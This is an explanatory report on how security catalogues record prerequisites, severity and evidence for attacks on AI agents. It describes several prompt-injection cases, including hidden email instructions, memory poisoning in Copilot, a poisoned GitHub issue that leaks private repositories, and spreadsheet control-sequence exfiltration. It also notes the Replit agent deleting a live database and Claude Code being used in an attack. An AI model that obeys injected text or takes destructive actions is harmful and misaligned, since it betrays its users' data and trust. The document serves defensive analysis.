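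MITRE's ATT&CK, the framework for conventional attacks, describes the campaign from the victims' perspective and lists its steps in the form "the adversary used Claude Code to" scan a network or extract credentials. It classes access to Claude Code as a capability the attacker obtained, alongside ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic objects that this hides what was unusual about the campaign. It counted 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as for many attackers it considers medium-risk, and pointed out that ATT&CK did not yet have a technique for a model deciding what to do next and doing it without a person. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of how capable its product is, but the omission is real, because a list of steps looks the same whether a person or an agent chose each one.

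Catalogues of agent incidents also disagree about such cases. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents with a malicious owner from the set they rebuild, reasoning that the agent did what its owner wanted. AIR's rules put agents operated by an adversary under OWASP's ASI10, Rogue Agents. OWASP's example for that category is the Replit deletion, so a search for ASI10 can return both an agent that obeyed a spy and an agent that disobeyed its user.

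## Prerequisites: what must hold for an attack to succeed

Even when an entry identifies the right attacker, a defender also needs to know the attack's prerequisites, the conditions that must hold for it to succeed, to judge whether it would work on her system. In the invented email attack, the prerequisites depended on the company's settings, the employee's request and the model's response to the hidden line, so a defender could change only some of them.

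### Four groups of prerequisites

Some prerequisites concern the attacker's access and knowledge. The stranger needs the employee's address and a rough idea of how the assistant works. Direct prompt injection requires no special privileges. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned page can carry an indirect attack to every user whose application retrieves it. However, some methods for hiding instructions in images and audio require full access to the model's internals.

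The victim may have to do nothing, click once or make a routine request. An assistant that sorts new mail automatically could read the stranger's message without the employee doing anything. If the assistant asks before sending anything, she has to click "approve". In the version described earlier, she only has to ask for a summary. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed slightly more from the user. A document about Albert Einstein contained instructions for Copilot to summarise it as requested and then ask whether the information was helpful. Either answer, yes or no, led Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory.

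The developer or the company that runs the agent usually decides the system's configuration and permissions, including which sources the agent reads, which files it can open, which actions need approval and which filters check its inputs.

Finally, the model must be susceptible to the injected text. Brodt and colleagues class the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic, whereas an injected database command has a predictable effect. Prompt injection can fail because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker may not have to overcome that training if he asks for something the model would ordinarily do, such as forwarding a file.

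Susceptibility also depends on the attacker's message and the user's task. Chang and colleagues took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, paired each with a randomly chosen attack and ran them on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, without any added defence. No attack succeeded. They then had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack concerned the same subject as the user's task, depended on a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. Seven of the 40 (17.5%) then succeeded. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because they had chosen Luna partly for its strong results on the original cases. Still, a catalogue entry that called Luna resistant because of those results would mislead readers who face attacks like the rewritten ones.

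### How older security schemes record prerequisites

Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) is a catalogue of methods for attacking computer systems. MITRE's draft *Schema Documentation* (2023) defines its fields. The "Prerequisites" field describes the conditions that must exist for an attack of that type to succeed. Two other fields cover the skills or knowledge an attacker needs and the resources required, such as tools or IP addresses. All three fields are optional. Prerequisites are written in prose, so a search could not easily separate what the victim does from what the system allows. For example, an entry for the email attack could list "the employee asks for a summary" beside "the assistant can send mail".

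CAPEC also links each method to the software weaknesses it exploits. According to MITRE, every prerequisite must hold, but any one of the listed weaknesses may be enough. Attacks on agents often involve both kinds of condition. The assistant must have some way to send the contract out, but either a mail tool or an image loaded from the attacker's server would do. If an entry lists both routes as prerequisites, a defender might think that blocking one of them is enough.

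The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The official text of the current version, 4.0, is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), published by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. Five of the values used to calculate the score record prerequisites. The last column below shows how an analyst might fill them in for the invented email attack.

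| Metric | Possible values | What it records | Email attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | How close the attacker must get | Network, if the assistant is an online service |
| Attack Complexity | Low, high | Whether the attacker must get around a protective measure | Low without a filter, high if the attacker has to evade one |
| Attack Requirements | None, present | Conditions of deployment or execution that enable the attack but do not exist mainly for protection | Debatable |
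| Privileges Required | None, low, high | The access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User Interaction | None, passive, active | What another person must do | Passive |

The User Interaction metric works well for agents. FIRST defines "passive" interaction as limited and involuntary, which fits an employee who asks for a summary without knowing about the hidden line. The value would be "active" if she first had to accept a security warning, and "none" if the assistant sorted the mail by itself.

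The model's susceptibility is harder to classify. One of FIRST's examples under Attack Requirements is a race condition, which may take several attempts because the attacker doesn't fully control the timing. An unpredictable model is similar, but the metric has only two values, so a model that follows the hidden line once in 1,000 attempts would be scored "present", just like one that follows it nine times in ten. An analyst could also treat the model's trained refusals as a protective measure and raise the Attack Complexity. The definitions of the two metrics don't make clear which approach is right.

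FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the target. If an attack requires a specific configuration, analysts must assess the system as if it were configured that way. If only one company in 50 let the assistant send mail without approval, the base score would be the same as if all 50 did. A company can adjust the score for its own protections, but the published score doesn't show how common the dangerous configuration is. For an agent, it also isn't obvious which settings analysts should assume and which they should record as requirements.

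NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes the attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge. The distinction is useful because a former employee may know exactly how an assistant works but no longer have an account on it. Slides by Apostol Vassilev, the report's lead author, list four capabilities: control over the training data, control over the model, control over the source code, and the ability to send the model queries. None of these quite describes the stranger in the email attack, who controls a message that the assistant will later retrieve. According to the OECD's summary, the full report also covers indirect prompt injection and agents. Capabilities and knowledge describe only the attacker, so an entry for the email attack also needs to record the employee's request and the permission to send mail.

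### Three conditions for data theft

A company checking its own agents may prefer a shorter test based on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could leak the data. All three are part of the system's configuration, so the company can look for them without knowing who might attack.

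The three conditions are necessary for theft through indirect prompt injection if a defender interprets them broadly enough. Willison counts any attacker-controlled text or image that could reach the model as untrusted. The system's own labels can be narrower. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker adds invisible instructions to a legitimate "skill", a file of guidance that a user installs for an agent. The system treats the skill as trusted because the user chose it. The skill is still untrusted by Willison's definition, but a defender who checked only sources labelled "untrusted" would miss it.

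The route by which data leaves can be just as hard to spot. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on Google's coding environment Antigravity in which a poisoned web page gets the model to collect credentials and code. A second, web-browsing agent then sends them to a malicious site. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, the agent doesn't use any tool to send the data, so a list of its tools would not reveal the route. A user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet, and a hostile cell makes the model put data from other rows into its answer as a control sequence. The Mac's Terminal program interprets the sequence and sends the data out in a request for a web address.

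The three conditions also need not hold at the same time. An agent with long-term memory may read a hostile document in a conversation that contains no private data. If it stores the document's instructions, it can follow them weeks later and leak private data from another conversation.

The conditions are not sufficient for a theft either. The model may ignore the instruction, a filter may catch it, or the employee may never make the request that brings it into the prompt. Willison's description of the combination as a "nasty security hole" is still defensible, because a hole can exist even if some attempts fail. No current mitigation offers full protection, so a defender has good reason to treat an agent with all three capabilities as unsafe.

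Willison's proposed conditions are for data theft and don't carry over to other harms. The table compares the spreadsheet attack with three cases in which nobody steals data. In one, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to follow a setup guide containing a disguised command. In another, from Chang and colleagues, an instruction in an invoice makes the agent report the wrong total. The last is the Replit deletion, which had no attacker.

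| Case | Harm | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Customer data leaks | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Setup guide | A malicious command runs on the user's computer | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Invoice | The summary gives $50 in place of $500 | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Replit | The agent deletes a live database | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

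The three conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for these other harms. These harms depend on whether the agent can take a damaging action, such as deleting files or paying money, or whether a person will rely on a false answer. An agent that meets all three conditions still can't pay a fraudulent invoice if it has no payment tool. Removing an agent's internet access would make theft much harder, but the agent could still delete the company's database.

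### The nine dimensions

Chang and colleagues set out to describe an injection in enough detail to show which defences could stop it. They use nine dimensions, each with two categories. They included a dimension only if no other dimension fully expressed the same distinction and a change of category affected what a defence had to do.

| Dimension | Two categories | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
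| Source label | The system's policy labels the source untrusted or trusted | Restrictions on untrusted sources don't stop text from a trusted one |
| Fragmentation | One payload, or several that work together | A filter that checks inputs one by one may pass every part |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user, or hidden | A person can't spot an instruction that the page doesn't display |
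| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | A model may understand an encoding that a filter doesn't |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or dependent on a stated condition | A test that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change, or a change to memory, settings or skills | Deleting the original message may not end the attack |
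| Topic relation | Unrelated to the subject of the user's task, or related to it | A defence may confuse a related instruction with legitimate content |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Checking the names of tools doesn't catch a payment to the wrong account |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the user's task, or preserves it | A correct answer doesn't rule out a harmful side effect |

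To assign all nine labels, an analyst needs to know both the injected text and what the user asked for. The analyst can largely judge fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality from the text alone, but topic relation, intended effect and task completion also depend on the user's request. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to pay it. If the user wanted a summary, the instruction adds an action that nobody authorised. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice, an attacker would only need to change the account number, and the list of actions would still match the request.

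An instruction's source label, visibility and state modification depend on the system. One company may trust the source of an instruction that another company doesn't. A comment in a web page's code is hidden from someone viewing the page in a browser but not from someone reading the code. An instruction to remember something can't have a lasting effect on an agent without memory. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the instruction, the user's task and the system as a unit.

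Three of the labels (state modification, intended effect and task completion) record what the attacker intends, regardless of what happens in a particular run. If an attack is meant to leave the user's task intact but the model fails at the task, the label remains "task preserving". This keeps an entry stable when the same attack produces different results, but the entry then needs a separate field for the outcome.

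Some labels involve judgement. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but another analyst might file both under travel. They don't claim that their list of dimensions is complete, and suggest that agents that process images and audio may need another one for the medium.

Only some of the nine dimensions describe prerequisites. An attack from a trusted source requires the attacker to control something that the system trusts, and an attack on an agent's memory requires a memory that the agent can write to. Topic relation and task completion mainly affect whether anyone notices the attack. None of the dimensions covers whether the user must approve an action or how often a given model follows the instruction.

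### The GitHub MCP case as a complete entry

GitHub is a site where programmers store code in public or private repositories. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and GitHub's MCP tools let an agent work with a user's repositories. On 26 May 2025, the company Invariant Labs published an attack on this set-up. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the attack, and Chang and colleagues analyse it.

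The attacker posts what looks like an ordinary issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) in a public repository. The user asks an agent to deal with it. Instructions in the issue lead the agent to copy information from the user's private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A content author who can post in the public repository |
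| Attacker's access and knowledge | No access to the private repositories. The attacker must write an issue that looks worth investigating. |
| Victim's actions | A routine request to inspect and resolve the issue |
| Configuration and permissions | The agent can read the public issue, read the private repositories and open a public pull request. No filter or approval step stops it. |
| Model's susceptibility | The model follows the instructions in the issue |
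| Nine dimensions | Untrusted source; single payload; visible; directly interpretable; unconditional; no change to the agent's state; related to the user's topic; changes which actions the agent takes; preserves the user's task |
| Impact | Private information becomes public |
| Evidence | Researchers demonstrated the attack on a real system. Chang and colleagues mention no victim. |

The attack text is in plain view, in one piece, and needs no decoding. The attack depends more on the agent's permissions. Each permission is useful by itself to a programmer who works on both public and private code, but together they meet all three of Willison's conditions. If the agent could open only one repository in a session, it would have nothing private to publish. A tester could confirm this by limiting the agent to one repository and repeating the attack.

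Here, "unconditional" means only that the text of the issue contains no condition. The attack still depends on the user asking the agent to look at the issue, so a reader who took the label to mean "no prerequisites" would overestimate the danger.

Attacks with very different prerequisites can also have nearly the same nine labels. The disguised command in Claude's setup guide has the same labels as the GitHub attack except for interpretability, because the model has to decode the command. But the GitHub attack requires access to private repositories and a place to publish, while the setup guide attack requires an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. A defender can't infer these requirements from the labels, so the entry needs to list the permissions too.

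### Calculating the chance that several conditions hold

An attack with several prerequisites fails if one of them is missing. The probability that all of them hold follows from the chain rule. For three conditions A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Here P(B given A) is the probability of B among the cases in which A holds.

Suppose a stranger sends the hidden instruction to 2,000 employees. Half of them ask for something that leads their assistant to open the message. Of these 1,000 assistants, 200 run an old version of the software and 800 run a new one, which has a more resistant model and a better check on outgoing mail. Assume that these two protections work independently within each version. All the numbers are invented.

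| | Old version | New version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that open the message | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Model follows the hidden line | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Check would let the mail through | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Contracts stolen | 144 | 2 | 146 |

The chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.073, or 146 thefts among the 2,000 employees. The last factor is 73% because the mail gets through in 146 of the 200 cases where the assistant's model follows the hidden line. The overall rate for this step is only 22%, but most of the models that follow the line belong to the old version, where the check is weak too. Using the overall rate would give 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.022, or 44 thefts, less than a third of the true number.

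Multiplying separate rates is correct only when the conditions are independent. If they are correlated, the product can be too low or too high. Suppose a filter lets through half of an attacker's messages, and the model would follow half of them if there were no filter. The product is 25%. But if the messages that pass are mostly encoded, and the model follows only 20% of them because it can't decode most of them, the attack succeeds 10% of the time.

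Repeated attempts raise the same problem. In the invented example, an assistant that opens the message has a 14.6% chance of leaking the contract. If ten attempts on the same assistant were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.146)¹⁰, or about 79%. But the attempts are not independent, because the assistant runs the same version each time. When the calculation is done separately for each version, at least one of the ten attempts succeeds against nearly all the old assistants and about 2.5% of the new ones, which is 22% overall. Repetition helps the attacker much less than it would if the attempts were independent, because most failures come from assistants that are hard to attack every time.

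The older schemes don't supply the conditional rates that such a calculation needs. CAPEC has an optional field for the average likelihood that an attack will succeed, but MITRE acknowledges that it won't be accurate for every attack. FIRST's instruction to assume the required configuration sets one factor to 1. This makes sense for a company that has the configuration and wants to know how serious the flaw is, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many companies are exposed.

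### What investigators need to record

Researchers can list the prerequisites of an attack they demonstrate because they set up the conditions themselves. After a real incident, investigators have to reconstruct the attack's prerequisites from whatever records exist. Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of what those records should contain. The 23 experts who contributed to the list did so in their own fields and didn't necessarily endorse every part.

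They want reports to distinguish the tools available to the agent from those it used, and to include the exact inputs and responses for each call. They compare this to Android, where apps often request more permissions than they use. In the GitHub case, the calls would show the agent reading a private repository and opening a public pull request. The list of available tools would show whether the agent could have published the data another way, and so whether blocking pull requests would have been enough to prevent the leak.

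Autonomy also needs two entries, one for the freedom the design allows and one for the freedom the agent had during the incident, because these may differ. Pustozerova and colleagues contrast an agent whose code makes private data public after a person clicks "approve" with one that a user has authorised to run continuously without supervision. Only the first incident required someone on the victim's side to approve the action. A product description may not show how much autonomy the agent had at the time, since this can vary between tools or from moment to moment.

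When a person gives a task to an agent that passes part of it to others, the fault may lie with the original request, a malicious agent later in the chain, a compromised tool or a garbled message between agents. Every component may also work as intended, with the weakness arising only from their interaction. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore ask for the full chain of delegation, the messages between agents and the trust boundaries between them. Without these, an investigator might know which agent leaked a file but not whose instruction it followed or why it had permission.

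Records this detailed may contain personal data and trade secrets, and an attacker could target a company simply to force it to disclose confidential information in a report. A compromised agent might also alter its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant storage, but leave open which items should be mandatory and how much of the evidence the report itself should include.

Memory is the easiest element to lose. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of everything the agent reads and writes, and of the origin of any outside data, because the manipulated text may be in the prompt only briefly. The EU AI Act's rules on keeping logs for at least six months don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short. If an agent stored a malicious instruction in January and acted on it in September, a company that deleted its logs after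 six months would see the agent following its own memory but have no record of the document that put the instruction there.

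## Impact: what an attack could do and how severity is scored

Once a defender knows that an attack could succeed on her system, she needs to know what it would cost her. Most of the impacts that catalogues record fall into six classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of data | An email assistant forwards a contract to a stranger |
| Unauthorized change | An agent reports the wrong total from an invoice |
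| Loss of service | Text on a web page stops an agent from retrieving the page's content |
| Loss of money | Text on a web page gets an agent to make a PayPal payment |
| Code execution | An agent runs a command hidden in a setup guide |
| Physical effect | An agent at a water plant shuts off a city's supply |

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found web pages with instructions meant to block retrieval, and the security company Forcepoint found one with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. These pages show what their authors intended, but not whether any agent complied. OWASP invented the water plant scenario.

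The classes overlap. Code execution often leads to the others, because a command on the victim's computer can copy files, delete them or shut the machine down. A fraudulent payment is both an unauthorized change and a loss of money.

### Permissions limit the impact

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use only the tools and accounts available to that agent, so the same injected text can do more harm through one agent than another. Forcepoint therefore considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarize pages, but calls an agent that can send emails, run commands or process payments a high-impact target.

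OWASP's category for this problem is excessive agency. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes it as a system having more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications moved it from sixth place to third, according to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026).

A company has to check what its agent can actually reach, which may be more than it meant to allow. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an agent keeps administrative credentials from an earlier session and uses them in later work. Even a summarizer without tools can contribute to a loss. If its summary includes a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank details, an employee who trusts the summary may send money to the wrong account.

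The number of stages an attack has in Brodt and colleagues' kill chain doesn't measure its severity, because the impact depends on the agent's permissions. The three-stage attack on Freysa cost real money, while several five-stage attacks were research demonstrations. An extra stage can spread the damage to other users, but it also gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

### Possible, demonstrated and actual harm

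An entry's impact field can describe the worst an attack could do, what it did in a test, or what a victim suffered. In the worst case, EchoLeak could leak anything that Copilot can retrieve for the victim, but researchers have only demonstrated the attack, and there is no known victim. In the Replit case, the deleted database was an actual loss.

Researchers' disclosures sometimes reveal harm. Kumar and colleagues code one such case as realized because Copilot's cache returned working credentials and the contents of private repositories. In another case, someone used an exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of a software package.

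A severity score usually measures the worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base CVSS score as the worst-case severity, without regard to any particular system. A flaw can therefore have a high base score with no known victims, and a report of real thefts would not change that score.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

A CVSS base score combines eleven values. Five describe what the attack requires and were covered earlier under prerequisites. The other six describe its impact. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists these as the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system, and the same three losses in any other system the attack affects. Each of the six is rated high, low or none.

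The table below scores the hidden line in the invented email against three versions of the assistant. In each version, the attacker needs no account and has no filter to evade, and the employee only asks for a summary. The employee's mailbox or computer counts as part of the vulnerable system, and the attack affects no other system.

| What the assistant can do | Worst result | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Availability loss | Base score |
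|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the message | A false summary | None | Low | None | 5.3 (medium) |
| Search the mailbox and send mail | Theft of a contract | High | Low | None | 7.1 (high) |
| Run commands on the employee's computer | Full control of the computer | High | High | High | 8.7 (high) |

The attacker sends the same email each time, so the difference comes entirely from the assistant's permissions. If the commands also gave the attacker full control of other systems on the network, the score would rise to 9.4, which is critical.

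The six impact values don't record how much money is lost, so a fraudulent payment of $50 and one of $5 million could both count as a high loss of integrity. The base score also combines damage with difficulty, so a more harmful attack can score lower than a less harmful one. OWASP gives its water plant scenario, in which a city's water is cut off, a base score of 6.9 (medium), which is lower than the score for stealing one contract. This is partly because the water plant attack has to start from a highly privileged laptop on the local network.

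### How AIVSS adds the agent's capabilities

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

An analyst rates ten characteristics of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how far it acts without human approval
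- the breadth and power of its tools
- how far natural language controls its actions
- its use of information about its surroundings
- the variability of its behaviour
- the difficulty of tracing its decisions
- its memory
- its ability to change identity or role
- its links with other agents
- its ability to modify itself

For tools, 0 means read-only access or none, 0.5 means a mixture of reading and writing within tight limits, and 1 means broad access to powerful systems. The final score is

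AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T] × M.

C is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T depends on the evidence for the attack. It is 1 if attackers are already using the attack, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The agent's capabilities add part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10.

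Suppose an analyst gives the three email assistants totals of 2.5, 4.5 and 6, and uses OWASP's default values of 0.97 for T and 1 for M. The summarizer then scores 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 6.4. The version that sends mail scores 8.4, and the one that runs commands scores 9.5. The most powerful assistant gains the least, 0.8 points compared with 1.1 for the summarizer, because its CVSS score was already closer to 10.

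OWASP illustrates the purpose of AIVSS with a database flaw that has a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw becomes critical in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. This comparison assumes the same CVSS score in both deployments. But OWASP also tells analysts to include every system the agent can reach through its tools when they assess CVSS impact. Analysts who follow that instruction count the tools twice, once in C and again in F.

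AIVSS scores also bunch near the top. OWASP's first six worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 8.9 to 10.0. OWASP advises users to compare severity bands and ignore differences within them, but five of the six examples are critical, which gives a defender little help in choosing what to fix first. A flaw with strong protections, however, can never rate above medium, whatever the agent controls, because its score is multiplied by 0.67 and so cannot exceed 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it using reports of how well protections work.

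Evidence of real attacks makes very little difference to the score. In one example, an insider poisons the documents that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw's score would rise from 8.9 to 9.0 if attackers began using a published exploit for it. OWASP defends the small difference by arguing that attackers can reuse prompt injections without compiling any code, and that AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. A published attack is therefore easy to copy, but it works only on systems that meet its prerequisites.

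AIVSS may be more useful for choosing a repair. In OWASP's example, a flaw scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS. The agent's capabilities account for most of the AIVSS score, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy rather than concentrating on the flaw.

### Ratings that include a judged likelihood

In DREAD, an older method, experts rate a threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 50 attacks on language models used in education. It rated token smuggling (disguising forbidden words to get them past a filter), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks as critical.

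Damage and affected users describe impact. The other three criteria describe how easily someone could find, carry out and repeat the attack, which adds a judgement about likelihood. When all five are combined in one number, an easy attack that does little harm can outscore a harder one that does a lot. For example, if the experts average five ratings out of 10, a prank rated 2 for damage and 9 for everything else gets 7.6, while an attack rated 10 for damage, 9 for affected users and 3 for the rest gets 5.6. Zahid and colleagues consider the five criteria independent, but an attack that is easy to carry out is often easy to repeat, so the score may count the same advantage twice.

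The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scheme for rating jailbreaks that addresses this problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, raters give each jailbreak two scores for severity and two for likelihood, all from 0 to 3. The severity scores measure how much capability an attacker gains over existing tools and how widely the jailbreak applies. The likelihood scores measure how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. The gain in capability limits the combined rating, so an easy jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new can't rank high. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

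In both methods, "likelihood" is an opinion about how easy an attack would be. Neither method requires a count of actual attempts.

### Severity mistaken for risk

The usual objection to severity scores is that people treat them as risk scores. Risk depends on both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is in a particular deployment. A company might run a command-executing agent on an isolated test machine that holds nothing valuable, and an email assistant in its legal department. The command-executing agent has the higher base score, but the email assistant may well be the greater risk.

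FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says in a heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. Trend Micro's *What Is CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System)?* lists overreliance on base scores for risk analysis among the problems that FIRST identified in the previous version. Version 4.0 therefore labels a score CVSS-B if it uses only the base values, and CVSS-BTE if it also includes threat and environmental values. Threat values reflect information about attacks, and environmental values reflect a company's own protections and the importance of the system. FIRST strongly recommends using both, and Rapid7 (2023) considers the resulting score a much better approximation of risk.

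Given this reply, FIRST isn't claiming too much, but each company still has to do most of the work of adjusting scores. The NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, does not supply scores customized to an organization's environment. If a company omits the threat and environmental values, FIRST applies defaults that assume the highest severity for both. An unadjusted score is therefore pessimistic by design, and a reader who doesn't know this may take it as a forecast.

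OWASP distinguishes severity from risk less clearly. It calls the amount that an agent's capabilities add to the CVSS score the "Agentic AI Risk Score", and it wants security teams to use the AIVSS ranking as the main input when deciding what to fix first. OWASP forbids averaging the scores because they are ordinal, so a step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. But the ten ratings that go into each score are just as rough, and the formula adds them with equal weight. OWASP is also working on decision trees that would turn the scores into recommendations for particular organizations.

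Records of actual losses could help test these judgements, but public sources rarely say how much was lost. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss out of their analysis of AIR because too few sources reported it. Too few also reported the agent's authority or whether the damage could be reversed. The agent's level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, so AIR can't show whether broader permissions lead to larger losses, as the scoring systems assume.

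## How catalogues grade evidence that an attack works or has been used

A severity score estimates only how much damage an attack could do. Several catalogues separately grade the evidence that an attack has worked on a real product or that criminals have tried it. Their scales look alike and sometimes use the same words, but one may grade a general method, another a flaw in a single product, and another a particular event.

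### ATLAS's three maturity levels

MITRE added a field called "Technique Maturity" to the ATLAS data in September 2025, in version 5.0.0. It has three levels, which depend on the evidence behind a technique's use:

- **Feasible** means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that the technique was effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
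- **Realized** means that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident against an AI system.

The same release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, which brought the totals to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques.

Whether a technique counts as feasible or demonstrated depends on the system under attack. The invented email attack is feasible if a student gets it to work on a home-made assistant, and demonstrated if a red team gets it to work on a realistic copy of the company's assistant. Whether a technique counts as demonstrated or realized depends on who carries out the attack and in what circumstances. The definitions don't include success rate, so a technique that worked once in 1,000 attempts on a realistic system would rank above one that worked every time in a laboratory.

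MITRE assigns the level to a technique as a whole. Its definition requires only one real incident for indirect prompt injection to count as "realized", and the label then covers both a crude line of text on a web page and an elaborate email like EchoLeak's. A company that sees this label can conclude that somebody has used indirect injection against some AI system, but not that anyone has attacked assistants like its own.

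At first the field was part of the downloadable data file. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced a filter for it on the ATLAS matrix, the chart of techniques on the website, to help users prioritize "emerging versus mature threats". MITRE had also begun to update ATLAS monthly, so a level can now change more quickly.

The definitions of the levels don't depend on a technique's age, although the words "emerging" and "mature" suggest that techniques move up as they get older. A technique might stay at "demonstrated" for years because criminals have easier methods, or go straight to "realized" because a criminal found it first. A defender who filters out everything below "realized" may therefore miss attacks that already work on the products she runs.

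### Why ATT&CK and ATLAS admit different techniques

ATT&CK, MITRE's framework for conventional attacks, favours techniques that attackers have already used. According to Trackr.Live, a third-party site, MITRE's analysts review each proposed technique, require documentation of real use and leave out theoretical attacks. MITRE may be more flexible in practice than this suggests. The argument for requiring real use is that defenders have limited time, and unused techniques would take some of it away from those in use.

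For ATLAS, MITRE also accepts demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Valuta* traces ATLAS to an earlier matrix of attacks on machine learning, which used ATT&CK's format to help security analysts navigate an unfamiliar subject. Cunningham and Dotter give a more urgent reason, which is that companies are quickly moving AI from experiments into daily operations and need to understand how adversaries may attack it.

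Each approach has a weakness. A catalogue of observed attacks depends on somebody noticing them. In the invented email attack, the employee sees a normal summary, and without a log of the assistant's tool calls the company may never discover the theft. So attacks on agents could be missing from such a catalogue even if they happen often. A catalogue that accepts demonstrations depends instead on what researchers find interesting, which may be a new method or a famous product.

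ATLAS's approach seems better for planning tests, because agents are new and few incidents are on record. ATT&CK's is better for deciding what to fix first. The maturity field lets ATLAS serve both purposes to some extent, as long as people who copy a technique into their own documents also copy its maturity level.

Two techniques from the first ATLAS update of 2026 show why the level matters. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, contributed to both. One, *AI Service API*, came from a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API as a hidden channel for its operator's commands. The other, *AI Agent Clickbait*, covers web pages that lure a browsing agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code. Zenity's example is a hypothetical company whose agent reads hidden instructions while researching suppliers. Both descriptions use the same format, so a reader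 who saw only the descriptions might assume the evidence was equally strong.

### Three schemes for flaws in products

Other schemes grade the evidence for one flaw at a time. CVSS 4.0, the severity scheme described earlier, has a metric called Exploit Maturity, and FIRST makes the organization using the score responsible for setting it. The metric has three substantive values:

- **Unreported** applies if there is no known public exploit code, no reported attempt and no known tool that makes the attack easier.
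- **Proof-of-Concept** applies if exploit code is public but there are no known attempts or public tools of that kind.
- **Attacked** applies if someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or if tools that simplify the attack are available, publicly or privately.

So a flaw can count as "attacked" even if nobody has attacked it. This part of the definition is awkward for prompt injection because a program that writes injected text for many assistants arguably simplifies an attack on each of them. An analyst who took that view could rate almost any prompt-injection flaw as attacked.

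If the organization leaves the metric at its default, "Not Defined", FIRST scores the flaw as "Attacked". The organization should update the value as often as possible and use several sources, since many are incomplete.

Earlier versions of the metric graded how reliably exploit code worked, which would be useful for agents. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces the old definitions. "Proof-of-Concept" described code that didn't work in all situations and might need substantial changes by a skilled attacker. "Functional" code worked in most situations where the flaw existed, and the top grade included code that worked every time. Version 4.0 does not grade reliability. If the text of an injected email is public and nobody has reported an attack, the email counts as Proof-of-Concept whether a model follows it once in 100 attempts or 90 times.

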